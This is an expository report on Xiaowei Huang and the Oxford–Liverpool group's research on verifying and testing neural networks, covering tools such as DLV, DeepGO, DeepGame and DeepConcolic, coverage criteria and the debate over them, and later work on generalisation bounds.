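# Xiaowei Huang and the Oxford–Liverpool group on verifying and testing neural networks

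## The first verifiers, 2016 to 2020

Xiaowei Huang is a professor of computer science at the University of Liverpool who studies how to show that neural networks are safe to use. His best-known work began in 2016 at the University of Oxford, where he and Professor Marta Kwiatkowska built one of the first verifiers for deep (many-layered) neural networks. From then until about 2020, the two of them, their colleague Daniel Kroening and several younger researchers published together, first from Oxford alone and then from Oxford and Liverpool. This report calls them "the Oxford–Liverpool group" for convenience, although they were not an institution.

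### Adversarial examples, testing and verification

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic units and produces a score for each possible label. It then chooses the label with the highest score. Training sets the network's parameters, often millions of them, from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rules for recognizing a stop sign. In 2013 and 2014, teams led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy drew attention to a weakness in such networks. An attacker can change an image so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the network gives it a different one. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

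In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) pointed out that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the standard for a correct label is human perception. They chose a narrower property, now usually called local robustness, which holds when the network gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. The distance can be Euclidean (the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values) or Hamming (the number of pixels that differ), among others. Local robustness is defined for one input at a time, so a network can be robust at one photograph of a stop sign but not at another.

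Testing and verification are two ways to check whether a neural network has a given property. A tester runs the network on chosen inputs and looks for failures. Any failure found is real, but finding none proves nothing about untested inputs. Verification establishes, under stated assumptions, that the property holds for all inputs in a region. There are usually too many inputs to check one by one. If ten pixels of a grey image can each take any of 256 values, there are about 10^24 possible images.

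### Where Huang and Kwiatkowska came from

Huang and Kwiatkowska both started in model checking rather than machine learning. In model checking, a program explores the states a system can reach and checks a logical formula against them. Huang had worked at the University of New South Wales before Oxford, and his page at the University of Liverpool lists many earlier papers on logics for multi-agent systems. These logics describe what each agent knows and what a group of agents can bring about, and the papers cover how to check such claims by machine. Kwiatkowska's field was probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to reach a bad state. Their early work on neural networks reflects this training in its many exhaustive searches, two-player games, and proofs about what a search has covered.

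Huang, Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu, who wrote the 2016 paper, were all at Oxford when it appeared. By October 2017 Huang was listing Liverpool as his affiliation. Kwiatkowska, Kroening, Wu, Wenjie Ruan and Youcheng Sun still listed Oxford in the group's papers of spring 2018. Ruan and Wu were Huang's co-authors in these years, but they are not on his list of students and postdocs.

### DLV

The 2016 paper, with Huang as first author, came with a program called DLV (Deep Learning Verification). A revised version of the paper appeared in 2017 at CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification. The code page by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, lists Huang as the developer to contact about the software.

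1. The user picks an input and a region around it in which a person would see no difference. The region can lie in the space of pixels or in that of a hidden layer, where a "point" is the list of values that the layer's units take.
2. The user, or a built-in heuristic, picks manipulations. These are small fixed steps that raise or lower some of the values. The heuristic keeps only the values furthest from the layer's average.
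3. The steps turn a continuous region into a finite set of points. DLV starts from the original point and applies step after step until each chain of steps leaves the region. If the label never changes along any chain, and the boxes that the steps span cover the whole region, the network counts as safe with respect to those manipulations.
4. DLV then moves one layer deeper. It computes a region there that covers the previous one, and steps fine enough for a sequence of them to reproduce each step of the layer before. It repeats the search, and carries on until the label changes or it reaches the output layer.
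5. When the label changes in a hidden layer, DLV works backwards to an image that produces those values.

Z3, an SMT solver, does much of the arithmetic. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be satisfied. Z3 handles the search within a layer, matches one layer's steps to the next layer's, and does part of the mapping back to an image.

Huang and colleagues illustrated the procedure on a toy network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units each, trained to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. The given input is (3.59, 1.11), and the region extends one unit in each direction. With steps of one unit, the search in the input layer checks nine points: the centre and the eight around it. All nine have the same label, although the curve cuts through the region, passing between the points. In the first hidden layer, DLV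 selects two of the 20 units and steps through their values instead. These steps correspond to different input points, one of which lies on the far side of the curve, so the verdict changes from safe to unsafe.

Huang and colleagues proved that a "safe" verdict from DLV holds for every point in the region if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that a step cannot hide a label change between its two ends. The one-unit steps in the example above were not minimal, which is how nine points could miss the curve. Huang and colleagues wrote that computing minimal manipulations is not practical. For digital images, one could in principle make the search complete by shrinking the steps to a single level of brightness, but it would then take too much computation to run. The layer-to-layer fit in step 4 is also approximate, because when they computed it exactly, the steps came out so small that the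 search took too long. DLV also splits the selected values into small groups ("features") and assumes, without checking, that these are independent.

So when DLV returns "unsafe", it also provides an image that anyone can feed to the network. A "safe" verdict means that a structured search over part of one layer found no such image. The image experiments support this reading. On a network with 600,810 parameters for the standard MNIST set of handwritten digits, DLV searched up to 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. For most images, it found a label change within 100 changed values, taking up to several minutes per image. With a limit of 40 changes, the search reached the output layer and returned "safe".

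They also tried VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters. DLV got it to label a street sign "bird house" by changing 6,346 values in the second layer, 0.2% of that layer. For another street sign, DLV found no misclassification after searching 20,000 of the layer's 3.2 million values, or about 0.6%.

Judged only as a way to find adversarial examples, DLV was respectable but not outstanding. On 500 MNIST images, it succeeded 98% of the time at its most generous setting, with an average Euclidean distance of 0.27. JSMA, a rival attack based on saliency maps, reached 99% with an average distance of 0.11. Huang and his co-authors also acknowledged that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of features and has "prohibitive complexity for larger images".

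### Reluplex, at the same conference

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented a quite different verifier, *Reluplex* (2017), at CAV. It handles networks whose units compute max(0, x), the ReLU function, and translates the network into linear constraints plus one ReLU constraint per unit. Each ReLU has two cases (on or off), and trying every combination is infeasible for more than a few dozen units. Reluplex solves the linear part first, temporarily lets ReLU constraints stay violated, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repair fails. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, who built on Reluplex in *DeepSafe* (2017), describe it as sound and complete, with no condition about minimal steps.

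The method was limited by network size. Its main trial was on the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 300 ReLU units each. Huang and colleagues noted that their MNIST network had 630,016, and doubted that an approach that encodes the full network would scale that far. Their doubt was fair, but the comparison is a little generous to DLV, which ran on large networks because it examined only a small part of them.

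### Bounds in place of enumeration

Another of the group's tools, DeepGO, directly addressed the gap between the points. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) used a network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. If the constant is K, moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most K times d. A single run of the network therefore bounds the output for every nearby input.

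Take a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 with constant 2, and suppose that f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 1.4. Going right from 0, the function can fall no faster than the line 1 − 2x. Going left from 1, it can fall no faster than 1.4 − 2(1 − x). The two lines meet at x = 0.4, at height 0.2. So f cannot drop below 0.2 anywhere on the interval, and 0.4 is the place to look next, because only there could it get that low. In general, for two neighbouring points a and b,

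lowest possible value = (f(a) + f(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2

next point to evaluate = (a + b)/2 − (f(b) − f(a))/(2K)

Suppose the next evaluation gives f(0.4) = 0.9. Applying the first formula to each part of the interval raises the lower bound from 0.2 to 0.55, and the lowest value seen so far falls from 1 to 0.9. The true minimum therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.9. DeepGO repeats this until the gap is smaller than a tolerance the user sets. To verify local robustness, it defines f as the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right label, and bounds the maximum of f. If the maximum is not above zero, no input in the region changes the label.

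Nothing in this depends on what happens inside the network, as long as it has a Lipschitz constant. The authors proved that layers with sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and softmax functions have one, so DeepGO could take on networks that Reluplex could not express. Depth and number of units hardly matter to the running time, either. On six small networks with two inputs each, DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average. Reluplex needed 1 minute 55 seconds for the smallest, with 100 units, and 13 minutes 58 seconds for one with 200, and it timed out on the other four. SHERLOCK, a third verifier, took almost 8 minutes on a network of 1,000 units that DeepGO finished in 1.8 seconds. (The authors took the rivals' times from an earlier publication; those runs were on a stronger machine.)

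But DeepGO is best suited to two inputs. For several inputs it nests one search inside another. For each trial value of the first pixel it minimises over the second, and so on. If each search took 20 evaluations, a plain nested scheme would need 400 for two pixels and about 26 billion for eight. DeepGO orders the work more efficiently than that, but the authors proved that the problem is NP-complete, with complexity measured by the number of inputs that may change. In their MNIST experiments they shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and let eight pixels vary. The results are strong within those limits. For one image of a zero, the network's confidence started at 99.95%, and no change to the eight chosen pixels could push it below 74.36%. On a nine, another network's confidence could fall to 1.8%. These results cover only eight of the 196 pixels, though, and an attacker could change others.

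The second problem is the constant itself. A constant that is far too large slows the search, so DeepGO can estimate it during the run as the steepest slope seen so far times a safety factor. The DeepGO paper argues that this does no harm in the long run, but a real run stops early. In the example above, the only slope visible after two evaluations is 0.4. With a safety factor of 1.5, the estimated constant would be 0.6 and the floor 0.9, although the function might go down to 0.2. A bound from an estimated constant is therefore a good guess until someone shows that the estimate was high enough.

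### Searching as a game

The group also developed a testing method that needs no access to a network's internals. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) treats the search for an adversarial example as a game. The first player picks a feature of the image, the second picks pixels in that feature and changes them, and they take turns until the network's label for the image changes. The features come from SIFT, an older computer-vision method that finds visually prominent spots without a neural network. Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play Go, explores the game through random playouts and spends more effort on promising moves.

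Matthew Wicker and his co-authors tested their method on the winning network of a public contest to recognise traffic lights from dashboard cameras. On average, the method took 0.3 seconds per image and altered the label by changing 4.85 of the 37,632 input values. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. They also photographed traffic lights in Oxford, printed an adversarial version and photographed the print from several angles and distances, and the network still misclassified it.

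The paper proves that a failed search guarantees safety if the steps are small enough for the network's Lipschitz constant and the search has explored the whole game. The authors estimate that the game tree for small images has roughly 1000^20 nodes, too many to explore fully, so in practice the method is a testing tool.

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepGame, a program that estimates the maximum safe radius of an input, which is the distance to its nearest adversarial example. Min Wu was first author, and Wicker worked on the paper as a visiting undergraduate at Oxford. DeepGame uses tree search to find an upper bound, since the radius can be no larger than the distance to any adversarial example. It uses the A* algorithm to find a lower bound, exploring outwards from the image and using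 the Lipschitz constant to avoid overestimating the distance to the nearest label change. Both bounds improve the longer the program runs.

In this version the two players cooperate. If the first player instead tries to prevent a label change, the value of the game measures how robust the image's most robust feature is. For one picture of a ship from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, every feature was fragile beyond a Euclidean distance of 1.75, while at least one was robust at 0.48.

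In theory, DeepGame's upper and lower bounds converge to within an error that depends on the step size. For a 28 by 28 image and Euclidean distance, the error is at most 14 times the step. In the experiments, the bounds stayed far apart. For one MNIST digit, the upper bound fell to 2.84 and the lower bound rose to 0.012, so DeepGame proved only a tiny ball around the image safe. Single rounds of the lower-bound search went from minutes to hours as the tree grew, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of input values.

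### Counting changed pixels

Another tool used the Hamming distance, which here counts the pixels that differ between two images. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), six members of the group, Ruan, Wu, Sun, Huang, Kroening and Kwiatkowska, asked how many pixels one must change to fool a network, on average over a set of test images. The paper appeared at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in 2019, according to the University of Liverpool's *Publications* page.

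The program, L0-TRE, starts by changing one pixel at a time. For each pixel, it tries values across the whole range and records the largest drop in the network's confidence. If even the worst case doesn't change the label, the program goes on to pairs, then triples, each time raising by one the lower bound on the number of pixels that must change. For the upper bound, it combines the most damaging changes until the label flips. The trials are independent, so a graphics processor can run huge batches of them at once, for many images.

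The group ran L0-TRE on 15 networks, including five large ones for the ImageNet photograph collection. They also proved the problem NP-hard. The lower bound must stall once there are too many combinations of pixels to check. An MNIST image has 784 single pixels, 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples.

Wu and colleagues later compared the group's programs purely as attacks. They used the first 1,000 test images from each dataset, with a ten-minute limit, and included an attack from outside the group, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (CW). The table gives averages per image. SafeCV is the program by Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska.

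| Program | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |

In two years the group cut its time per digit from three minutes to a few seconds or less, and matched one of the best attacks of the time. But these figures are for finding failures. DeepGame got its results using a version of A* that gives up the lower bound and therefore the proof.

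## Testing networks like software, 2018 to 2021

The group's verifiers gave proofs only for small networks, a handful of pixels, or tiny changes to an image. In 2018 some of its members took up the more modest aim of testing networks systematically and measuring how thorough the tests were.

This work drew on the background of Daniel Kroening, then a professor at Oxford, who is best known for CBMC, a model checker for C programs. CBMC unrolls a program's loops a fixed number of times, translates the result into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any input can break a stated rule. Youcheng Sun, then a researcher at Oxford, was first author of the two main papers on testing, and Huang co-wrote both from Liverpool.

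The group turned from proof to testing for two reasons, scale and industrial practice. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) noted, among other limits of existing verifiers, that constraint solvers could handle only hundreds of neurons, or units. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) pointed out that industry relies mainly on testing, and that safety standards already set out how thoroughly critical software must be tested. They hoped that a measured level of coverage would justify some confidence even when the tests found no failure. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body.

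### From neuron coverage to MC/DC

A coverage criterion specifies which behaviours a set of tests must exercise. The simplest one for ordinary software is statement coverage, which requires the tests to run each statement in the program at least once. This is almost useless for a neural network, because what the network has learned is in its parameters, and nearly every input runs through the same code.

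In 2017 the developers of DeepXplore, a testing tool from outside the group, proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test drives above a chosen threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give an example with six neurons. Four of them exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%, but only one exceeds a threshold of 0.75, which lowers coverage to 17%. Sun and his co-authors used a simpler rule that counts a neuron as covered if some test switches its ReLU on.

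They considered this too weak, since a few training images can be enough to reach 100%. They based a stricter criterion on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and which aviation guidance calls for in the most critical aircraft software. Suppose a program acts only if (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4. The whole expression is the decision, and its three parts are the conditions. Two tests are enough to make the decision and every condition both true and false. MC/DC also requires evidence that each condition can change the decision by itself, which takes four tests here. For example, two of the tests have b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 4, but only one of them has a > 3. The decision differs between them, so the condition a > 3 must have changed it.

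In the group's version, each neuron is a decision and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. The main criterion, sign-sign (SS) coverage, sets one requirement for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Two inputs satisfy it if

- the earlier neuron is on for one input and off for the other;
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its on/off state;
- the later neuron also switches.

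Coverage is then the fraction of requirements that the tests satisfy. Two adjacent layers of 67 and 22 neurons have 1,474 pairs, so tests that satisfy 1,400 of the requirements have 95% coverage.

However, the other neurons only have to keep their states, so their values may change. In an example from Sun and colleagues, changing the input from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1) switches off the first of three neurons, which goes from 0.4 to −1. The other two keep their states, and a neuron in the next layer drops from 0.8 to −14 and switches off. The first neuron and this later one therefore count as a covered pair. But the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, which stayed on but rose from 0 to 2, and which connects to the later neuron with a weight of −7. Had only the first neuron changed, the later one would have fallen to 0, which still counts as on. SS coverage is therefore weaker evidence of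 cause and effect than MC/DC, which can hold the other conditions in a program fixed because they are only ever true or false.

Three companion criteria deal with changes of value. The first requires a later neuron to switch when no neuron in the earlier layer does. The second requires a large change in the later neuron's value when one earlier neuron switches, and the third requires such a change when none does. The user decides what counts as large. In the experiments, the threshold was at least a doubling for one of these last two criteria and a fivefold increase for the other.

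Sun and his co-authors tried all four on ten small MNIST networks, each at least 97% accurate. SS coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. They also ran the method on VGG16, the large network that DLV had searched in part, by grouping neurons into sets and sampling 2,000 pairs of sets. Depending on the size of the sets, 10.5% to 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial.

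### DeepConcolic

A criterion is of little use without a way to find tests that meet it, and random inputs rarely do. The group's answer was DeepConcolic, a tool by Sun, Wu, Ruan, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Kroening. Concolic testing, a method from ordinary software testing, alternates concrete runs of a program with symbolic constraint solving. DeepConcolic applies it to networks in a loop:

1. It runs the existing tests and looks for the unmet requirement, and the test, that are closest to each other. For neuron coverage, this means the neuron that comes nearest to switching on, after an adjustment for the different scales of the layers.
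2. It solves for a new input that meets the requirement and differs as little as possible from that test.
3. It keeps the new input if it is close enough to an image whose correct label is known, and then starts again. It gives up on a requirement that takes too long.
4. At the end, it checks the whole set for adversarial examples, by comparing the network's label for each test with its label for the nearest known image.

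Step 2 is possible because a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. For example, a neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ has the value −0.3 at the input (0.2, 0.5), so it is off. If the solver measures distance by the largest change to any single input value, the smallest change that switches the neuron on is to raise x₁ and lower x₂ by 0.15 each. This gives (0.35, 0.35), where the neuron's value is 0. DeepConcolic counts 0 as on; if the value had to be positive, each input would have to move by just over 0.15. DeepConcolic then adds the new point to its tests. If the network labels this point differently from the original, it is an adversarial example.

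For a neuron deeper in the network, the solver holds every neuron in the earlier layers in its current state. This keeps the problem linear, but the solver can miss inputs that would reach the goal with some of those earlier neurons in a different state.

Starting from one random image, DeepConcolic reached 96% to 98% neuron coverage on an MNIST network, depending on how it measured distance. DeepXplore reached 81% to 83%. On CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic reached 85% to 99% and DeepXplore 78% to 83%. But DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours.

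The share of adversarial examples varied far more. The table gives results for neuron coverage, SS coverage and boundary coverage, which requires neuron values outside a normal range. "Largest change" is the distance used in the example above, limited to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Pixels changed" is limited to 100 pixels.

| Criterion | MNIST, largest change | CIFAR-10, largest change | MNIST, pixels changed | CIFAR-10, pixels changed |
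|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| SS coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

Some of these examples differed from the original by the smallest possible change, one brightness level or one pixel. But the strictest criterion, SS coverage, gave the smallest share, 0.02%. The comparison between criteria isn't quite fair, since the tests for SS and boundary coverage started from 1,000 images and targeted only some of the neurons. In the experiments on the ten MNIST networks, SS coverage gave at least 5.8%. The share evidently depends a great deal on the network and the set-up, so it is a poor basis for comparing networks.

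DeepConcolic can also search for steep slopes, that is, pairs of nearby inputs with very different outputs. Around one MNIST image, a million random pairs had slopes of at most 3.23, while DeepConcolic found one of 10.38. This result also matters for the verifier DeepGO, which can estimate a network's Lipschitz constant from the slopes it encounters.

### Does coverage find faults?

Both papers present their adversarial examples as evidence that the criteria are useful. In May 2019, in the same conference session as a demonstration of DeepConcolic, Li and colleagues offered another explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They argued that adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the finely divided space that such criteria define. A tool that searches close to known images will therefore find them whether or not coverage is a sensible goal.

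Li and colleagues used natural images to test whether coverage measures the power to reveal faults. According to *NPC* (2022), a later paper on coverage, they compared test sets of equal size in which the network misclassified different shares of the images. If coverage measured that power, the sets with more errors should have scored differently, but scores on the existing criteria did not distinguish them. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) likewise summarises the result as no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images. Later in 2019, Dong and colleagues reported in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that improving coverage does not help to make a network more robust.

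The objection fits DeepConcolic well, since its solver is designed to stay as close as possible to an existing test. The obvious control would have been a set of equally close inputs chosen without regard to coverage. Sun and colleagues used random inputs as a baseline for slopes, but not for adversarial examples.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They added a term to two standard attacks that favours activating more neurons. By varying the weight on this term, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, which classified digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They then measured the correlation between neuron coverage and how often a test set fooled the network, for each combination of the eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive (above 0.7), and 33 were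 negative. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the highest weight. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, and in many cases it skewed the network's answers towards a few labels.

Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded that raising neuron coverage is likely to harm fault detection. The evidence that coverage is unreliable is stronger than the evidence that it is harmful. Most of the correlations were weak, and for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, the average across networks was within 0.1 of zero. An attack would also be expected to succeed somewhat less often when it is optimized for a second goal. Harel-Canada and colleagues wrote that they were only warning against making neuron coverage the objective, not calling it useless.

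Harel-Canada and colleagues did not test MC/DC for networks either, so their results are direct evidence against neuron coverage but only indirect evidence against the group's own criteria. The argument by Li and colleagues applies to both. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) includes MC/DC and notes that previous evaluations had left it out.

### Features and likely inputs

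Huang's later work at Liverpool addressed both weaknesses, though not always as an explicit reply. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation of Hidden Features*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) cite neither critique, but they start from the premise that single neurons have no clear meaning. They use standard statistical methods to extract a few features from each layer, each a combination of neurons that vary together across the training data. They then divide each feature's range into intervals and connect the features of neighbouring layers in a Bayesian network, a diagram with tables that record how often each interval occurs given the intervals in the layer before.

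The tables yield two measures. Feature coverage is the share of intervals that the tests exercise often enough, and it corresponds to neuron coverage. Feature-dependence coverage is the same share for the links between layers, and it corresponds to MC/DC. In one of their examples, four features have eight table entries each, and the tests leave one entry empty for each of two features. Feature coverage is 100%, but feature-dependence coverage is (8 + 8 + 7 + 7)/32, or about 94%.

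Berthier and colleagues built this method into DeepConcolic and tried it on two small MNIST networks. The tool found adversarial examples, mostly in its first 30 to 40 attempts. But only about 10% to 60% of attempts produced a new test, depending on the run, and coverage often stopped rising for long stretches. New inputs often missed their target interval, and Berthier and colleagues acknowledged that the search may never improve coverage. The method's tables also grow exponentially with the number of features per layer. The method makes the meaning of coverage clearer, but they did not show that higher feature coverage finds more of the faults that matter.

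The other line of work concerned which faults matter. An adversarial example that no user will encounter may not be worth finding. In 2021 Xingyu Zhao, Wei Huang, Xiaowei Huang and colleagues proposed looking for "operational" adversarial examples, which lie near inputs that are likely in actual use. A longer paper, first released in 2022, turned this idea into a method called hierarchical distribution-aware testing. The method starts from images that are both typical of the data and probably fragile, then searches around each one for a change that causes an error and still looks natural. This answers Li and colleagues more directly, because it no longer treats all adversarial examples as equally good evidence. Its weak point is the estimate of which inputs are likely, since inputs in actual use may differ from the training data.

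Continued research on coverage has not settled the dispute. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers and still listed the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Many of the methods they cover are simply based on the assumption that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes finding errors more likely.

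Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined NLC, a prominent criterion from 2023 that measures how widely neuron values spread. They showed that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with values of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's creators had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%.

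The group's 2018 definition avoids this problem. Once a pair of tests satisfies a requirement, further tests can't undo it, and the score can't exceed 100%. In the Bayesian version, further tests can undo coverage. If an interval must occur in at least 1% of tests, one occurrence in 100 tests covers it, but adding 100 tests without it makes it uncovered again.

### Recurrent networks and explanations

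The networks discussed so far take in a whole image at once, but a recurrent network reads a sequence, such as the words of a review or the frames of a video, and carries an internal state from one step to the next. Wei Huang, Sun, Zhao, Ruan, Xiaowei Huang and two others built testRNN for such networks and published the work in 2021. Xiaowei Huang lists its test metrics among his team's work in *TrustAI*, a page of software demonstrations. One of its criteria concerns the size of the internal values, another how much they change from one step to the next, and a third the patterns they form over several steps. Only a criterion that takes account of time can distinguish two tests that produce the same range of values in a different order. testRNN finds tests with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters inputs and keeps the most useful ones.

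In 2020, Sun, Hana Chockler, Huang and Kroening borrowed another technique from software engineering, statistical fault localisation, this time to explain a network's decisions. The technique ranks a program's statements by how strongly running them correlates with failing a test. Their method applies the same statistics to the pixels of an image. It hides many different sets of pixels, runs the network on each altered image and records whether the label stays the same. A pixel ranks high if, for example, the label stays the same in 90 of 100 runs in which the pixel is visible, but in only 20 of 100 in which it is hidden.

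They then start from a blank image and restore pixels in order of rank until the network gives the original label again. The restored pixels, a small part of the image, are the explanation. If a patch of snow is enough for the network to label an image "wolf", a person can see at once that something is wrong. But the ranking is statistical, so a smaller set of pixels might also have been enough.

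## What the younger researchers went on to do, 2019 to 2026

Min Wu, Wenjie Ruan and Youcheng Sun co-wrote many of the papers described so far with Huang, but none of them was his doctoral student. Huang did supervise Gaojie Jin, who began a PhD at Liverpool in 2019. He also took on postdocs from elsewhere, including Ronghui Mu, whose main PhD supervisor was Ruan.

| Researcher | Relation to Huang | Latest known post |
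|---|---|---|
| Gaojie Jin | PhD student, 2019–2023, with Xinping Yi as co-supervisor | Lecturer, University of Exeter |
| Min Wu | Co-author; doctoral student of Kwiatkowska at Oxford | Postdoc, Stanford University |
| Wenjie Ruan | Co-author; postdoc at Oxford, 2017–2019 | University of Liverpool (2025) |
| Youcheng Sun | Co-author; postdoc at Oxford, also on Huang's list of postdocs for 2018–2019 | Assistant professor, MBZUAI |
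| Ronghui Mu | Postdoc, 2023–2024 | Lecturer, University of Exeter |
| Xingyu Zhao | Postdoc, 2021 | University of Warwick |
| Yi Dong | Postdoc, 2021–2023 | University of Southampton |

Sun's case is the least clear. Huang's page at the University of Liverpool lists Sun among its postdocs and research associates and gives Manchester as Sun's current employer. But the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi lists Sun on its faculty and gives Manchester and Queen's University Belfast as earlier posts. It mentions only one postdoc, at Oxford.

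After a PhD in Adelaide, Ruan worked on a mobile robotics project at Oxford, then left for a lectureship at Lancaster and later a post at Exeter. Tianle Zhang, one of Ruan's doctoral students, lists Exeter for 2020 to 2022 and Liverpool from 2023, so Ruan probably joined Huang at Liverpool around then. Zhang also worked for Huang as a research associate.

### Weight correlation

Jin's PhD took up a different problem from the verifiers. A verifier deals with small changes to one input. Jin studied generalisation, meaning how well a trained network does on data it has not seen, and worked with PAC-Bayesian bounds. These apply to a whole distribution over a network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units). Let P be a distribution chosen before training, and Q the distribution after training, centred on the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice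 of m training examples,

average error on new data ≤ average error on training data + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))]

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 1,000 means that the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most 10 percentage points. A divergence of 5,000 allows 22 points.

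Earlier researchers had usually assumed that the weights in Q vary independently. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, argued that this is unlikely after training. They defined a layer's weight correlation as the average absolute cosine similarity between its neurons' weight vectors. Two neurons with weights (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while two with weights (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. For convolutional layers, they compared filters instead of neurons.

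If P and Q are both Gaussian, the divergence contains the term

½ ln(det Σ_P / det Σ_Q)

where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices, which record how the weights vary together. The determinant is, roughly, a measure of the volume that the distribution fills. Jin and colleagues kept the weights in P independent, but gave those in Q a correlation of ρ, equal to the layer's weight correlation. For N equally correlated weights of unit variance, the determinant is (1 − ρ)^(N−1) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

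For three weights this is (1 − ρ)²(1 + 2ρ). It falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.5 at ρ = 0.5, which adds ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, to the divergence. A layer of three neurons with 1,000 inputs each has 1,000 such triples, so the total increase is about 347. In the example above, this would raise the divergence from 1,000 to 1,347 and the permitted gap from 10.1 to 11.7 points.

The theorem holds for any Q, though, correlated or not. Two neurons can have similar trained weights even when the random variation around those weights is independent. So the argument for including correlation depends mainly on whether it helps predict how well real networks generalise.

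Jin and colleagues trained nine networks on CIFAR-10 and ranked them by several measures computed from the weights, without any test data. They then compared these rankings with the gaps between test loss and training loss. Of the 36 possible pairs of networks, the measure that included correlation put 29 in the right order, compared with 24 for the same measure without correlation and 26 for the best older measure. The corresponding values of Kendall's τ, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, were 0.61, 0.33 and 0.44.

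That is encouraging, but nine networks is a small sample. The paper's final formula also omits the factor of ½ before the logarithm, which doubles the influence of correlation. Based on the paper's rounded figures, restoring it would probably reverse the order of two closely ranked networks and lower the 0.61 to about 0.56, which would still be the best score.

The measure can rank networks, but it doesn't give a useful limit on their error. The lowest value in the comparison was 34,100, for VGG11. Used as the divergence in the bound above, that value would allow a gap of 58 points, and the values for six of the nine networks would allow gaps of more than 100. Jin and colleagues fixed the assumed spread of the weights to compare networks, and did not try to make the bound tight. Huang's page describes this line of work as giving bounds that are "tighter, but still loose for large models".

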